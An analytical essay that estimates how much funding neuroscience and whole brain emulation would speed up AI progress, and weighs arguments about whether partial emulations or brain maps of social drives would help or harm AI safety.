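Renato Duarte, of the University of Coimbra's neuroscience centre, analysed how often neuroscience and AI papers cite each other. In *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026), he reports that the connection between the fields is real and growing, but narrow. AI contributes mostly tools to neuroscience, and much of what neuroscience contributes to AI is classical concepts. Duarte wants the fields to exchange more, yet he writes that the machinery of recent AI draws surprisingly little on neuroscience.

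The age of those concepts matters to a funder because new grants can't make already published results available sooner. An AI researcher who cites Hubel and Wiesel, for example, is using a result that has been public since 1962. AI papers could therefore cite neuroscience often even if new neuroscience did almost nothing for AI.

*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) looked further back, using the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers and their references, to follow AI research from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers often cited philosophy, geography and art, whereas modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. The study also describes a declining reliance on psychology and cognitive science. *After 1990 AI stopped citing work in psychology* (2024), a blog post about the study, interprets one of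 its charts as showing that citations of psychology peaked in the mid-1960s and then fell steadily until 1990. A reader of the post compared this to aviation, suggesting that books on aeroplanes probably also mentioned ornithology less after the Wright brothers.

Psychology supplied many of AI's older borrowings, so its decline is relevant here. That decline doesn't contradict Duarte's finding of a growing connection, because psychology and neuroscience are different fields, and because a connection can grow in number of papers while shrinking as a share of them. If 1,000 of 10,000 AI papers draw on neuroscience in one year and 3,000 of 100,000 do so a decade later, the number has tripled but the share has fallen from 10 to 3 per cent.

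One of two commentaries that The Transmitter published on Duarte's analysis argues that the rising absolute number of AI papers inspired by neuroscience shows substantial influence. It also argues that many design choices in current AI tools resemble supposed properties of the brain. But a resemblance can exist without influence, as with experience replay, which an engineer published before the best-known recordings of replay in rats. More papers inspired by neuroscience would speed up AI only if developers used some of the results in their leading systems.

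The other commentary argues that citations may underestimate neuroscience's influence, because people also carried ideas between the fields. James McClelland, for example, had a background in sensory neurophysiology and animal learning, and in the 1970s he began working on models of the mind with David Rumelhart, who later helped popularize backpropagation. McClelland says in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* that he "was never thinking about building an AI". His funders, the US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research, did not expect one either. This kind of influence also makes the effect of any single grant hard to predict.

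Researchers also stop citing what everybody knows. A paper on a new language model need not mention McCulloch and Pitts, although the model is made of units descended from theirs.

Citations can also give neuroscience too much credit. The Picower Institute's *biological intelligence artificial intelligence* promotes the influence of the institute, a brain research centre at MIT, by pointing to a paper co-authored by DeepMind researchers. That paper cites four papers by Matthew Wilson and three by Susumu Tonegawa, who both work at the institute. But the DeepMind paper was about how humans use replay. A database would record seven links from an AI company to neuroscience, even though the company's researchers were doing neuroscience themselves.

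### Which inventions made AI more efficient?

A citation to a minor paper counts as much as one to the transformer paper. Studies of algorithmic progress avoid this problem by measuring how much less computing power developers need to reach the same performance. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group, analysed more than 200 language model results published between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. They credited the transformer with nearly two years of that progress.

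Hans Gundlach and colleagues gave the transformer even more credit in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an estimate that training had become 22,000 times more efficient over the same period. They removed innovations from small models to measure the effect of each, but could explain less than a tenfold gain this way. They then compared designs at increasing scale and found that the transformer's advantage over an older recurrent design grew with the amount of computing. By extrapolating this trend and adding estimates from other studies, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the transformer.

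If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of the measurable progress since 2012 came from an invention that moved away from biology. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, also notes that biology inspired the foundations of AI but many modern advances have no clear parallel in biological computing. Essays in The Transmitter differ on how much this matters, and one predicts that AI will keep diverging from neuroscience.

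These efficiency studies compare one neural network with another, though, so they cannot measure the value of neuroscience's largest contribution, the artificial neuron itself. They are better evidence about the value of recent neuroscience, which is also closer to what a new grant would fund.

### An estimate of less than a day

The calculation comes from the appendix to a 2026 essay on whole brain emulation and the AI transition. The essay's author says that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly wrote the appendices and that they are less polished than the main text. The appendix describes its estimates as rough, and its method is simple enough to check by hand:

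speed-up = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × (the grant's share of relevant neuroscience spending)

In the central case, neuroscience accounts for 3 per cent of AI progress and $100 million buys 7 per cent of a year's relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives a speed-up of 0.21 per cent of a year, or about 0.8 days. The low case uses 1 and 5 per cent, which gives about 0.2 days. The high case uses 10 per cent for both, which gives about four days.

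The appendix labels these results as days "per year of AI timeline", but its reasoning implies that a single $100 million grant brings AI forward by 0.8 days in total, whether AI is five years away or twenty. Over ten years, neuroscience would contribute ten times as much to AI as it would in one year, but $100 million would be only a tenth as large a share of the neuroscience done in that time, so the two effects cancel. A funder would have to spend $100 million every year to gain 0.8 days for each year of the wait, or eight days if AI is ten years away.

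### Where does the 3 per cent come from?

The appendix sorts 20 innovations by how much neuroscience influenced them. Neuroscience strongly influenced two, the neural network and the convolutional network, meaning that it was a direct cause. It weakly influenced five, meaning that a connection exists but engineers or mathematicians could plausibly have reached the idea alone. These are temporal-difference learning, recurrent networks, experience replay, rectified linear units and attention. It had no meaningful influence on the other 13, which include backpropagation, the transformer and diffusion models (the usual method for generating images).

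The appendix uses this list to derive neuroscience's share of AI innovations: 20 per cent for the whole history of AI, which it calls generous, about 5 per cent for the past 15 years and almost nothing for the past five. It does not state how much a weak influence counts, though this makes a large difference to the result. The table shows neuroscience's share under three counting rules, and how much $100 million would speed up AI under each if that sum is 7 per cent of relevant spending.

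| Innovations counted | Weak influences count for nothing | Weak influences count half | Weak influences count in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 10% (2.6 days) | 22.5% (5.7 days) | 35% (8.9 days) |
| The 13 dated 2011 or later | 0% (0 days) | 7.7% (2.0 days) | 15.4% (3.9 days) |

Some of the labels are debatable. According to the Picower Institute's page, Matthew Botvinick of DeepMind credited Wilson's research on replay with directly influencing learning algorithms, whereas the appendix labels the influence weak. The publication dates support the appendix. The appendix also lists reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method for training chatbots on people's preferences, as having no neuroscience influence. That is correct for brain recordings, but the method belongs to a field that grew partly out of experiments on animal learning. Finally, the appendix dates rectified linear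 units to 2011, although Fukushima used them in 1980. Moving them to the earlier period would further reduce neuroscience's share of recent innovations.

Very little evidence supports the claim about the past five years, since the newest item on the list dates from 2022. AI companies have also published less about their methods in recent years, so an outsider might not know if they had borrowed something from a neuroscience paper.

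Giving each innovation equal credit is a more basic problem. A modern network needs both artificial neurons and backpropagation to work at all, so either could be given all the credit for what the network does. The list also leaves out computing power. Ho and colleagues found that growth in computing power improved language models more than better algorithms did. If this holds for AI in general, a field that supplied 10 per cent of the algorithmic innovations would account for less than 5 per cent of overall progress.

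As its second piece of evidence, the appendix compares spending, which it puts at $100–200 billion a year for AI research and $2–4 billion for neuroscience related to computation. It concludes that neuroscience probably accounts for no more than about 2 per cent of AI progress. It argues that if neuroscience were worth far more to AI than its share of spending, AI companies would be making an enormous mistake by not funding more of it.

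This argument is weak because AI companies get most neuroscience for free. Governments and charities pay for it, researchers publish the results, and a company that paid for more would help its competitors as well as itself. Companies would therefore underspend on neuroscience even if it were very useful to them. The only objection the appendix considers is that companies are too short-sighted to pay for speculative research.

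Taken literally, the spending argument makes the size of the neuroscience budget irrelevant. If a dollar of neuroscience helps AI exactly as much as a dollar of AI research, then $100 million for neuroscience has the same effect as adding $100 million to an annual AI research budget of $100–200 billion. That is 0.05 to 0.1 per cent of a year's spending, or four to nine hours' worth. The central estimate of 0.8 days, which many readers will find surprisingly low, rests on the quite generous assumption that neuroscience is two to four times as useful to AI, per dollar, as AI research itself.

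### Other budgets and a possible breakthrough

The essay gives three figures for world spending on the relevant kind of neuroscience. The main text puts basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion a year, citing a 2025 report on the state of brain emulation, which gives no source for the number. According to a footnote, Claude doubted this figure and preferred $2–4 billion. The appendix uses that range to compare neuroscience with AI, but uses $1–2 billion to calculate the grant's share of spending. Total neuroscience spending is around $30 billion, most of it for research on diseases.

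The appendix also covers a different way neuroscience might help. AI developers may be missing something fundamental about how brains compute, and if their current methods stop improving, neuroscientists might be the quickest to find it. The appendix's estimate assumes a 20 per cent chance per decade of a discovery that brings AI forward by five years. That averages one year per decade, which raises neuroscience's share of AI progress from 3 to 10 per cent.

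| Relevant neuroscience spending per year | Share that $100 million represents | Speed-up if neuroscience provides 3% of AI progress | Speed-up in the breakthrough case |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 20% | 2.2 days | 7.3 days |
| $1 billion | 10% | 1.1 days | 3.7 days |
| About $1.4 billion (central case) | 7% | 0.8 days | 2.6 days |
| $2 billion | 5% | 0.5 days | 1.8 days |
| $4 billion | 2.5% | 0.3 days | 0.9 days |

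The speed-up varies eightfold with the choice of budget, but stays within about a week even in the breakthrough case. The largest speed-up comes from combining the smallest budget with the most generous reading of the list, in which neuroscience provides 35 per cent of all progress. Under those assumptions, $100 million brings AI forward by about 26 days.

Some of these combinations are inconsistent, because both shares in the formula have to refer to the same research. If the relevant budget covers only $0.5 billion of basic neuroscience, neuroscience's contribution to AI should exclude ideas that came from psychology or medicine. Defining the field more narrowly makes the grant a larger share of its budget, but also leaves the field with fewer contributions to AI. The first row of the table is probably too high for this reason.

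An average also gives a misleading picture of a breakthrough. At $1.4 billion a year, the world would spend $14 billion on relevant neuroscience in a decade, and $100 million would be about 0.7 per cent of that. If every dollar is equally likely to produce the discovery, the grant has about one chance in 700 of bringing AI forward by five years and otherwise does nothing, which averages out to 2.6 days. A funder who thinks that five years' less preparation could be catastrophic should weigh that one chance in 700 against the good the grant might do.

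Even that risk may be exaggerated, because another laboratory might have made the same discovery soon afterwards. If the discovery would otherwise have come six months later, the average falls from 2.6 days to about six hours.

### The average dollar and a particular grant

The formula assumes that each new dollar helps AI as much as the average dollar did. Funders usually support the most promising projects first, so extra money may well achieve less than the average. Training people also takes time. The essay estimates that spending on brain emulation is in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, so a $100 million grant would equal several years' budget. Much of it would have to be spent on training and equipment before the field produced many results.

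The delay between a neuroscience finding and its use in AI reduces the effect further. Hubel and Wiesel's 1962 paper preceded Fukushima's model by 18 years and the network that read postcodes by 27. AI researchers can now test ideas much faster, but even half of the shorter delay would be nine years, and the essay's author thinks human-level AI will probably arrive within five to ten. Discoveries that come after very capable AI can't bring it forward. So the claim that the length of the wait makes no difference holds only if findings become useful quickly.

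This delay also makes history a less reliable guide to the effect of new spending. Both of the strong influences on the appendix's list date from before 1990. If they still help AI progress, that benefit comes from research funded decades ago, and dividing it by today's budget overstates what a new grant can do.

Targeting can push the effect the other way. A project to discover how the cortex learns could be far more useful to AI developers than the average project, though one to build a better machine for slicing brains could be far less useful. The central estimate is the wrong way to assess a company like Flourish, which has one goal and will either find something important or not. Applied to the $500 million Flourish reportedly raised, it would imply that the money brings AI forward by about four days.

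A funder can work out how useful a project would have to be to cause a given speed-up, rather than guess how useful it is. If an average $100 million neuroscience grant brings AI forward by 0.8 days, a project costing the same would have to be about 40 times as useful to AI to bring it forward by a month, and nearly 500 times as useful to bring it forward by a year.

A factor of 40 is conceivable. If one grant in a hundred produced all the ideas that AI developers used, those grants would be a hundred times as useful as the average. But a funder would have to pick one of them, deliberately or by accident, and McClelland's funders didn't know they had done so. A grant chosen without regard to its use for AI should therefore stay near the average, while one aimed at the brain's learning rules could be well above it. The factor may also change over time if emulation projects become more useful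 to AI developers as they approach success, which past averages wouldn't show.

The calculation also omits people who move from neuroscience into AI, as Demis Hassabis did. Their effect depends on what they would have done without their training in neuroscience, and someone who wanted to work on intelligent machines might have entered AI anyway, perhaps earlier. Until someone traces many such careers, it is hard to judge even whether this effect speeds up AI or slows it down.

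### If AI does the research

All these estimates assume that people do AI research at a fairly steady rate. The essay predicts that highly capable AI will supersede most of the intellectual work people do on brain emulation before it arrives. The same reasoning applies to neuroscience as a source of ideas for AI. Suppose a discovery about the brain would save AI engineers a year of searching. If AI systems can search ten times as fast by the time neuroscientists publish it, the discovery saves only about five weeks.

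AI systems might also make better use of neuroscience than people do. They could read the whole literature and test thousands of neglected findings, including some that engineers dismissed long ago. This would make neuroscience as a whole more valuable to AI, but it would raise the value of a new grant by less, because most of the findings worth testing would already be published. New data would matter more if the AI systems needed measurements nobody had yet made, such as recordings of how individual synapses change while an animal learns.

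If a grant causes automated AI research to begin a day earlier, each later advance also arrives about a day earlier, however fast that research becomes. More might happen in that day, but people would still lose only a day of preparation.

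## What would an unfinished brain emulation project give to AI developers?

Nobody has come close to copying a human brain, so past neuroscience is a poor guide to what would happen if someone seriously tried. In 2026 a critic of emulation research argued that such a project would do more harm than good by default, because it would give AI developers working pieces of the brain's intelligence long before it produced a person in a computer. Whether the critic is right depends on what those pieces are and how far researchers have got with each.

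### What an emulation needs

An emulation has to produce the brain's behaviour the same way the brain does. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it had none.

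Besides a wiring map and recordings of a living brain, researchers need a model of how each neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. They also need rules for how neurons change over hours and days, as synapses strengthen, branches grow and genes switch on and off.

The millisecond part is the easiest to write down. In a common simplified model, a neuron's voltage V rises with its input I and leaks back towards a resting level:

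τ dV/dt = (V_rest − V) + I

When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and V drops back. If the time constant τ is 20 milliseconds, less than 1 per cent of a brief input's effect remains after a tenth of a second. Loops in the wiring can keep activity going for longer, but a model whose connections never change can't form lasting memories.

The table gives roughly the best results so far in four species. Nobody has measured how useful each part would be to AI developers, so the last column is a judgement based on what today's AI lacks.

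| Part of an emulation | Worm (300 neurons) | Fruit fly (140,000 in the brain) | Mouse (70 million) | Human (86 billion) | Use to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map of structure | About ten animals | Whole brain, both sexes | 0.2% of a brain | 0.00007% of a brain | Some, as a source of wiring patterns |
| Recordings of activity | About half the neurons | Whole brain, but not cell by cell | Up to 1 million neurons | Hundreds of neurons | Some, if data became far more plentiful |
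| Responses within milliseconds | Detailed model of 136 neurons | Simple model of the whole brain | Model of 230,000 neurons in the visual cortex | Simple model with guessed wiring | Little, except for designing chips |
| Changes over hours and days | Missing from models | Missing from models | Short-lived changes only, in a model of rat cortex | Missing from models | Possibly a lot, for learning quickly and continually |

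Chemical signals are one reason why biologists can't predict the worm's behaviour from its wiring. In a 2023 experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers switched on neurons in the worm's head and recorded how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often took routes that researchers could not have predicted from the wiring map, because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no synapse with. No simulation of the worm includes these chemicals. Another group ignored the wiring, trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and could then predict activity about 14 seconds ahead. If errors kept falling at the same rate as the group added data, predicting two minutes ahead would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

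The most complete models are of the fly brain. Philip Shiu and colleagues built one from the wiring of about 127,400 neurons. They adjusted only one number, the strength of each synapse, and used the same value throughout the brain. Of the model's 164 experimental predictions, mainly about feeding and grooming, 91 per cent were right. But its neurons don't fire until something stimulates them. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body in March 2026. The simulated fly walks and grooms but can't form memories.

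The estimated cost of mapping the mouse brain has fallen sharply. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that a map would take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Asimov Press now estimates that the whole map would take five years and cost about $100 million. Recording the activity of every neuron is much further off. Brain tissue scatters light, so microscopes can pick out single cells only in the top 1 to 1.5 millimetres, and researchers will have to infer from their structure what most mouse neurons do.

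Even a wiring map of the human brain is a long way off. Finishing one within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at present speeds. A team at Fudan University in China has simulated 86 billion neurons, but it estimated the wiring from scans far too coarse to show single cells. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of new data, and notes doubts about whether this is feasible or would be useful. The Allen Institute, a research non-profit in Seattle, estimated in May 2026 that full emulations of the fly and the larval zebrafish could arrive in three to eight years, and a human one in a few decades.

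### Partial results come first

The critic starts from the claim that researchers will have parts of an emulation long before they have a whole one. Cells near the surface of the brain are easier to record than deep ones, common cell types are easier to study than rare ones, and responses within milliseconds are easier to model than changes over days. A project that works on all of these problems will solve some of them years or decades before others. Partial results would not come first if a team spent years building a scanner, learned nothing about the brain in the meantime, and then got all the data at once, but no real project works that way.

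An accurate model of how one human neuron changes over a month would count as a partial emulation, even though it couldn't speak or think. The critic thinks ordinary neuroscience is fairly unlikely to produce anything dangerous of this kind soon, because it does not aim at a working copy of a brain. An emulation project does, so it has to study the parts that make brains intelligent.

Events so far fit this claim well. Worm researchers published their first map of the worm's nervous system in 1986. Fly researchers had a whole-brain map and a model of feeding in 2024, and a simulated body that could walk in 2026. Neither group has a simulated animal that learns.

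### Would AI developers use the pieces?

The critic also claims that AI developers would take any piece of the project that gave them a new ability. Suppose a team publishes an emulation of a mouse brain that learns as mice do. Even if the team intends to test it for years before trying anything larger, another group could copy the emulated cortex, make it a thousand times bigger and train it with ordinary machine learning.

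Emulation researchers advertise this kind of use. The Allen Institute lists more accurate and efficient AI among the possible benefits of emulation, and Schons, writing for Asimov Press, describes emulations as a way to study the brain's solutions and apply them elsewhere. Flourish, which is looking for the brain's core algorithm, would be an obvious user of such findings.

People pick up partial results quickly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the map of a complete male fly brain. Pinheiro's *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft* (2026) reports that within weeks of the reconstruction, programmers had versions of the fly's nervous system running in computer games, trading bots and web browsers. There is no sign, however, that these experiments made AI more capable.

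The critic finds a precedent in AI safety research. Safety researchers published ideas about how intelligent systems work, and companies used some of those ideas to build more capable systems. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a plausible example, since safety researchers helped develop it and companies then used it to turn language models into popular products.

The argument goes further than Bostrom's claim in *Superintelligence* that a push for emulation might produce neuromorphic AI first. Bostrom reasoned that neuromorphic AI needs only some of the knowledge that emulation needs. A funder who chose emulation because it seemed safest could therefore end up with neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom considered the most dangerous option. But emulation depends more on detail than on understanding, so a project might collect details for years without discovering a principle that engineers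 could use.

The 2026 argument is meant to close that gap. The critic thinks developers could use a piece of brain that nobody understands, provided they can copy and train it. They might also add the piece to a conventional AI system, without having to build anything people would call neuromorphic AI.

### Why only a finished human emulation would help

The critic accepts that a complete human emulation would probably be worth its considerable risks. An emulated person could think faster than other people and improve their own mind, and might then find a way to prevent an AI disaster. But the emulation would need all the human traits that matter, including the ability to learn, form new concepts and care about others. A model that lacked some of these could be unsafe to run, while parts of it might still help AI developers. The critic therefore expects emulation research to be harmful when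 it has solved between about 5 and 95 per cent of the problem, and helpful only at the very end.

Suppose that a serious project does harm H by speeding up AI, whether or not it succeeds, and has a probability p of finishing in time to bring a benefit B. It is worth doing only if

p × B > H

If the project has a one in twenty chance of success, the benefit of success must be more than 20 times the harm for the project to be worthwhile. That condition is hard to meet if the harm is losing several years of preparation for AI, but easy if it is losing 0.8 days, the central estimate for an average $100 million of neuroscience. The decision therefore depends on the size of the effect, but the critic's argument gives only its direction.

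The benefit may also arrive more gradually than the critic's argument suggests. An emulation might stay faithful for a day and then drift because some of its rules for change are missing. A project could restart it every morning, run thousands of copies and have them leave notes for one another. Supporters of this idea would trust such copies more than an AI to judge each other's work. The critic doubts that copies lasting half an hour could solve hard problems, finds five to ten hours more plausible, and thinks a month would probably be enough. However, an emulation that stays human for a month already needs many of the rules for slow change, so restarting copies brings the benefit forward only somewhat.

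### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Zanichelli and colleagues expect that nobody will ever record every neuron in a living human brain. An emulation project would have to fill the gaps, and one obvious method is to train the missing parts until the whole model behaves correctly.

Training can then settle on the wrong strengths. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, A and B, that always fired together during the recordings and produced a response of 8. Strengths of 5 for A and 3 for B fit the recordings, but so do strengths of 2 and 6. If A later fires alone, the first pair gives a response of 5 and the second gives 2. A model of a human brain would have trillions of these strengths. If training rewards good performance, it will find strengths that work, whether or not they match the person's brain.

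For this reason, the critic thinks filling the gaps with machine learning would make the model much more capable but only slightly more human. The model might behave just like its original for thirty seconds and then diverge, because a training program chose its learning rules for their usefulness. In the process, the project would show AI developers how to turn fragments of a brain into a working system.

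Research on flies suggests, however, that accurate wiring data can keep a trained model close to the biology, at least for a small and well-studied circuit. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model from the wiring of the fly's visual system and trained its unknown settings until it could detect motion in clips from a film. The model then reproduced known features of the real cells, such as which directions of movement they respond to most strongly. When the researchers disrupted the wiring or the signs of the synapses, the model did much worse.

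In animals, researchers can also stimulate one neuron at a time, which would distinguish the two versions of the neuron in the example, but they can't do this across a living human brain. A human emulation would therefore rely more on training than a fly emulation does, and the human emulation's motives are the ones that matter.

### Secrecy and blind copying

A project would be unlikely to keep its partial results secret until the emulation was complete, because the work is so large. Mapping a human brain would require facilities that Zanichelli and colleagues compare to semiconductor factories. A secret project would also have to hire many of the field's few hundred researchers and keep them quiet, perhaps for decades. Some would leave, and even a rumour that a method worked would encourage others to try it.

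With a scanner that recorded every atom, a project could also copy a brain by simulating the scan, without learning how the brain works. No such scanner exists, and practical proposals for emulation save effort by using simplified neurons, training, or rules generalised from a few well-studied cells. Even if a project could copy a brain without understanding it, the copying tools would be a problem, because anyone who can copy a whole brain can copy a small piece of cortex.

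Copying only the fast electrical signals and leaving out learning would be more practical. This would give AI developers less to use, but it would also make the emulation much less valuable. The critic compares such an emulation, a person who lasts one minute, to a language model, which AI developers already have.

### Is a copy useful if nobody understands it?

Some supporters of brain mapping reply that simulation without understanding takes far too much computing power to be useful. Simulating every transistor in an old arcade game, for example, takes vastly more computation than running a program that follows the same rules. The Fudan team's simulation used 14,012 graphics processors and ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a real brain, so each second of brain activity took roughly 250 to 460 processor-hours, even with very simple neurons. An AI company would gain much more from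 knowing how the cortex learns.

Smaller emulations cost much less to run. Asimov Press estimates that a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 graphics processors, and a gaming computer can run a fly brain. So cost would not stop a developer from experimenting with a piece of cortex. But a working copy might not teach the developer much, since AI researchers can inspect every weight and activation in a language model and still can't explain most of what it does.

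The critic's scenario requires an emulated piece of cortex that learns better as developers enlarge and train it, even if they can't explain how it works. Nobody has shown that an emulation would improve this way. It would also have to outperform a transformer given the same amount of computing, and any biological detail that doesn't help it learn would put it at a disadvantage.

### What AI developers already have

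Language models already reproduce much of what people know, so a snapshot of a person's knowledge would add little. The way people work out things that nobody has taught them might be new, but a snapshot of a cortex doesn't show how it does this. The critic largely agrees, which is why both sides care most about learning. AI systems have also narrowed the gap with people in working out new things, and now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve. The brain's remaining advantages lie more in learning from little data and in continuing to learn.

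This is a problem for anyone who wants emulation as a defence against AI. If AI companies have nothing to gain from the brain, an emulated person may have no abilities that their systems lack, and could hardly stop them. But if an emulated person would have a decisive advantage, some of that advantage will probably exist in a computer before the emulation is complete, and AI developers could use it.

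The difficulty is much smaller if the advantage of emulations is their human motives rather than greater ability. An emulation no smarter than existing AI could still be worth having if people could trust it with work they would not give to an AI.

Supporters of brain mapping add that the basic facts about the cortex are already public. Scientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and atlases of the genes that its cell types use. The MICrONS consortium has released a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex and recordings of about 75,000 neurons in the same animal. If the cortex repeats much the same circuit throughout, a larger brain map would add little about the cortex. It would add more about the regions behind innate drives, which scientists know less well.

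The critic is less worried about mapping alone, although human cortex may differ from a mouse's in ways that matter to AI. The main objection is to a project that intends to complete an emulation, which requires the rules of learning as well as a map. The critic admits to not knowing which measurements would help AI developers, but argues that a project that ends with a working human mind must have had most of one at some earlier stage.

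### The historical record and a possible test

Few advances in machine learning since the 1980s needed new findings about the brain. The critic makes no strong claim about this history and doesn't think the argument depends on it. Neuroscience is hard and emulation has not got very far, so AI developers have had little to take. That they took little from projects without a working part is weak evidence about what they would take from a project that has one.

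That is reasonable, but it makes the argument hard to test against history, because any case in which developers took nothing from neuroscience can be explained by saying that neuroscience had not gone far enough.

A fly or zebrafish emulation that learns would allow a fairer test. If the Allen Institute is right, researchers could have such an emulation between about 2029 and 2034. They could put its learning rule into an ordinary network and compare it with the usual training methods, using the same data and amount of computing. The tasks should include some that brains do well, such as learning something new without forgetting something old.

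If the borrowed rule outperformed ordinary methods, and did so by more as the emulation became more accurate, partial emulations would contain abilities that AI developers lack. The critic's case would be much stronger, well before anyone had emulated a mouse. If accurate emulations of several animals learned as the animals do but their rules still did worse than ordinary methods, developers would have little reason to use parts of the emulations. A fly may learn too simply to settle the question for human cortex, so an emulated piece of mouse cortex that learns would be a better test. If the critic is right, that test would also be more dangerous, because publishing a positive result would show AI developers what to copy.

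## Does the effect depend on which part of neuroscience is funded?

An emulation project has to study the whole brain, but a funder can also pay for work on one region or one kind of measurement. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the choice matters a great deal. He agrees with the critic that a whole brain emulation project would probably do harm. But he wants more money for connectomics, because he thinks brain maps would reveal much more about where human motives come from than about how people learn.

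### Learning and steering

*Two subsystems* (Byrnes, revised 2026) divides the brain according to whether a part "learns from scratch". The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Its outputs are useless to the animal early in life and become useful with experience. The steering subsystem is basically the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains circuits specified by the genome, such as those for vomiting, getting goosebumps or recognising a nourishing taste.

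The steering subsystem also sends the learning subsystem rewards and other training signals. Byrnes thinks that squirrels and humans have broadly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but that a squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts while a human's rewards high status.

Each subsystem needs its own sensory processing. A dark shape growing above a mouse is often a bird. The genome can't wire the mouse's escape circuit to the cells in the visual cortex that recognise this shape, because experience determines which cells those will be, so the brainstem has its own, cruder visual detector. Social motives are harder to explain this way, because no brainstem circuit starts out with the concept of a friend, yet something in the brain makes kindness to friends feel good.

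Byrnes argues that AI developers need the brain's learning algorithm but not its social drives. He infers that intelligence doesn't depend on ordinary social drives because high-functioning sociopaths can master science and carry out elaborate plans. If developers copied the cortex first, they could attach any reward they liked, such as a growing bank balance, and get a capable system that didn't care about people. He would therefore like neuroscientists to understand the social drives before anyone understands the cortex.

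Sociopaths are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Byrnes concedes, they have some social instincts and would rather manipulate people than toys. A child with no interest in people at all might never learn to talk. Byrnes also accepts that a brain-like AI would probably need a few innate drives to become intelligent, including curiosity and perhaps an interest in human speech. But he expects engineers to build in these drives without a brain map. Machine learning researchers already reward programs for curiosity, and software that detects speech is easy to build.

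An older idea of Adam Marblestone's is harder to reconcile with the argument. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, he recalls proposing in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training goals, which help different parts of the cortex learn exactly what an animal needs. If he is right, the steering subsystem may be one reason brains learn from so little data. AI developers want to know how brains do that, so a map of the steering subsystem could help them too.

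### What a map would show

In 2023 Byrnes explained why connectomics is better suited to studying drives than learning. A map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned. Like a file of a trained network's weights, it contains very little about the learning procedure. The cortex also repeats similar circuits, so the samples already published show much of what a complete map would.

The hypothalamus and brainstem have little such repetition. Byrnes estimates that they contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function, and that researchers carefully characterise about ten of them each year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. Few researchers with a talent for algorithms study these regions, because most prefer the cortex, striatum or cerebellum.

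A connectome could help researchers decide where to look for the cells responsible for compassion, but it would not identify them. For example, a group of cells that receives signals about touch and faces and sends its output to dopamine neurons would be a better candidate than one that controls digestion. Researchers would still have to switch the cells on and off in a living animal and watch what the animal did.

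In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne ask the US Congress for $150 million over five years to map the brains of five animals: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies, so comparing their wiring might help identify the circuits behind social behaviour. The first complete mouse map would be ready at the end of the second year. Byrnes had some part in creating the proposal.

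Byrnes would most like a map of the human brain, because he thinks human social drives may differ in important ways even from those of chimpanzees. He hopes for a basic one around 2040, or 2050 if money is short, and scientists would then need years to interpret it. But he expects brain-like superintelligence within about 5 to 25 years, so the human map could easily come too late. A mouse or vole map could arrive in time, but might lack the human circuits that matter.

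Even a perfect account of human drives might not make an AI safe. Nobody has yet built a mammal's social circuit into an AI and shown that the AI behaves better. Human drives also include jealousy and the pursuit of status, and they can go wrong in surroundings evolution didn't prepare people for. For example, the taste for sweetness that once led people to ripe fruit now leads them to refined sugar. An AI's surroundings would be even less like those in which human drives evolved.

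### Does the anatomy support the division?

The best anatomical evidence comes from atlases that classify brain cells by the genes they use. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews mouse atlases from 2023 in which the cortex, striatum and cerebellum contain many copies of relatively few cell types, while the hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but a much greater variety of them. Neuroscientists had instead expected the cortex to be especially varied, and one estimate gave it as many as 1,000 cell types.

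Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law, in which N is the number of neurons in a region and a and b are constants:

number of cell types = a × Nᵇ

They put b below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. A region with ten times as many neurons would have only 1.3 times as many cell types if b were 0.1, but nearly 13 times as many if b were 1.1. This fits the idea that evolution enlarges the cortex by copying a standard design but has to specify each innate drive separately.

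The review is not an independent check on Byrnes, because Chen and Macosko thank him for inspiring the idea and helping with the writing. The atlases are better evidence, since researchers compiled them for other purposes. Their counts of cell types show that the genome specifies the hypothalamus in more detail than the cortex, as Byrnes would expect. But the counts don't measure learning, so they don't show that the cortex starts out blank.

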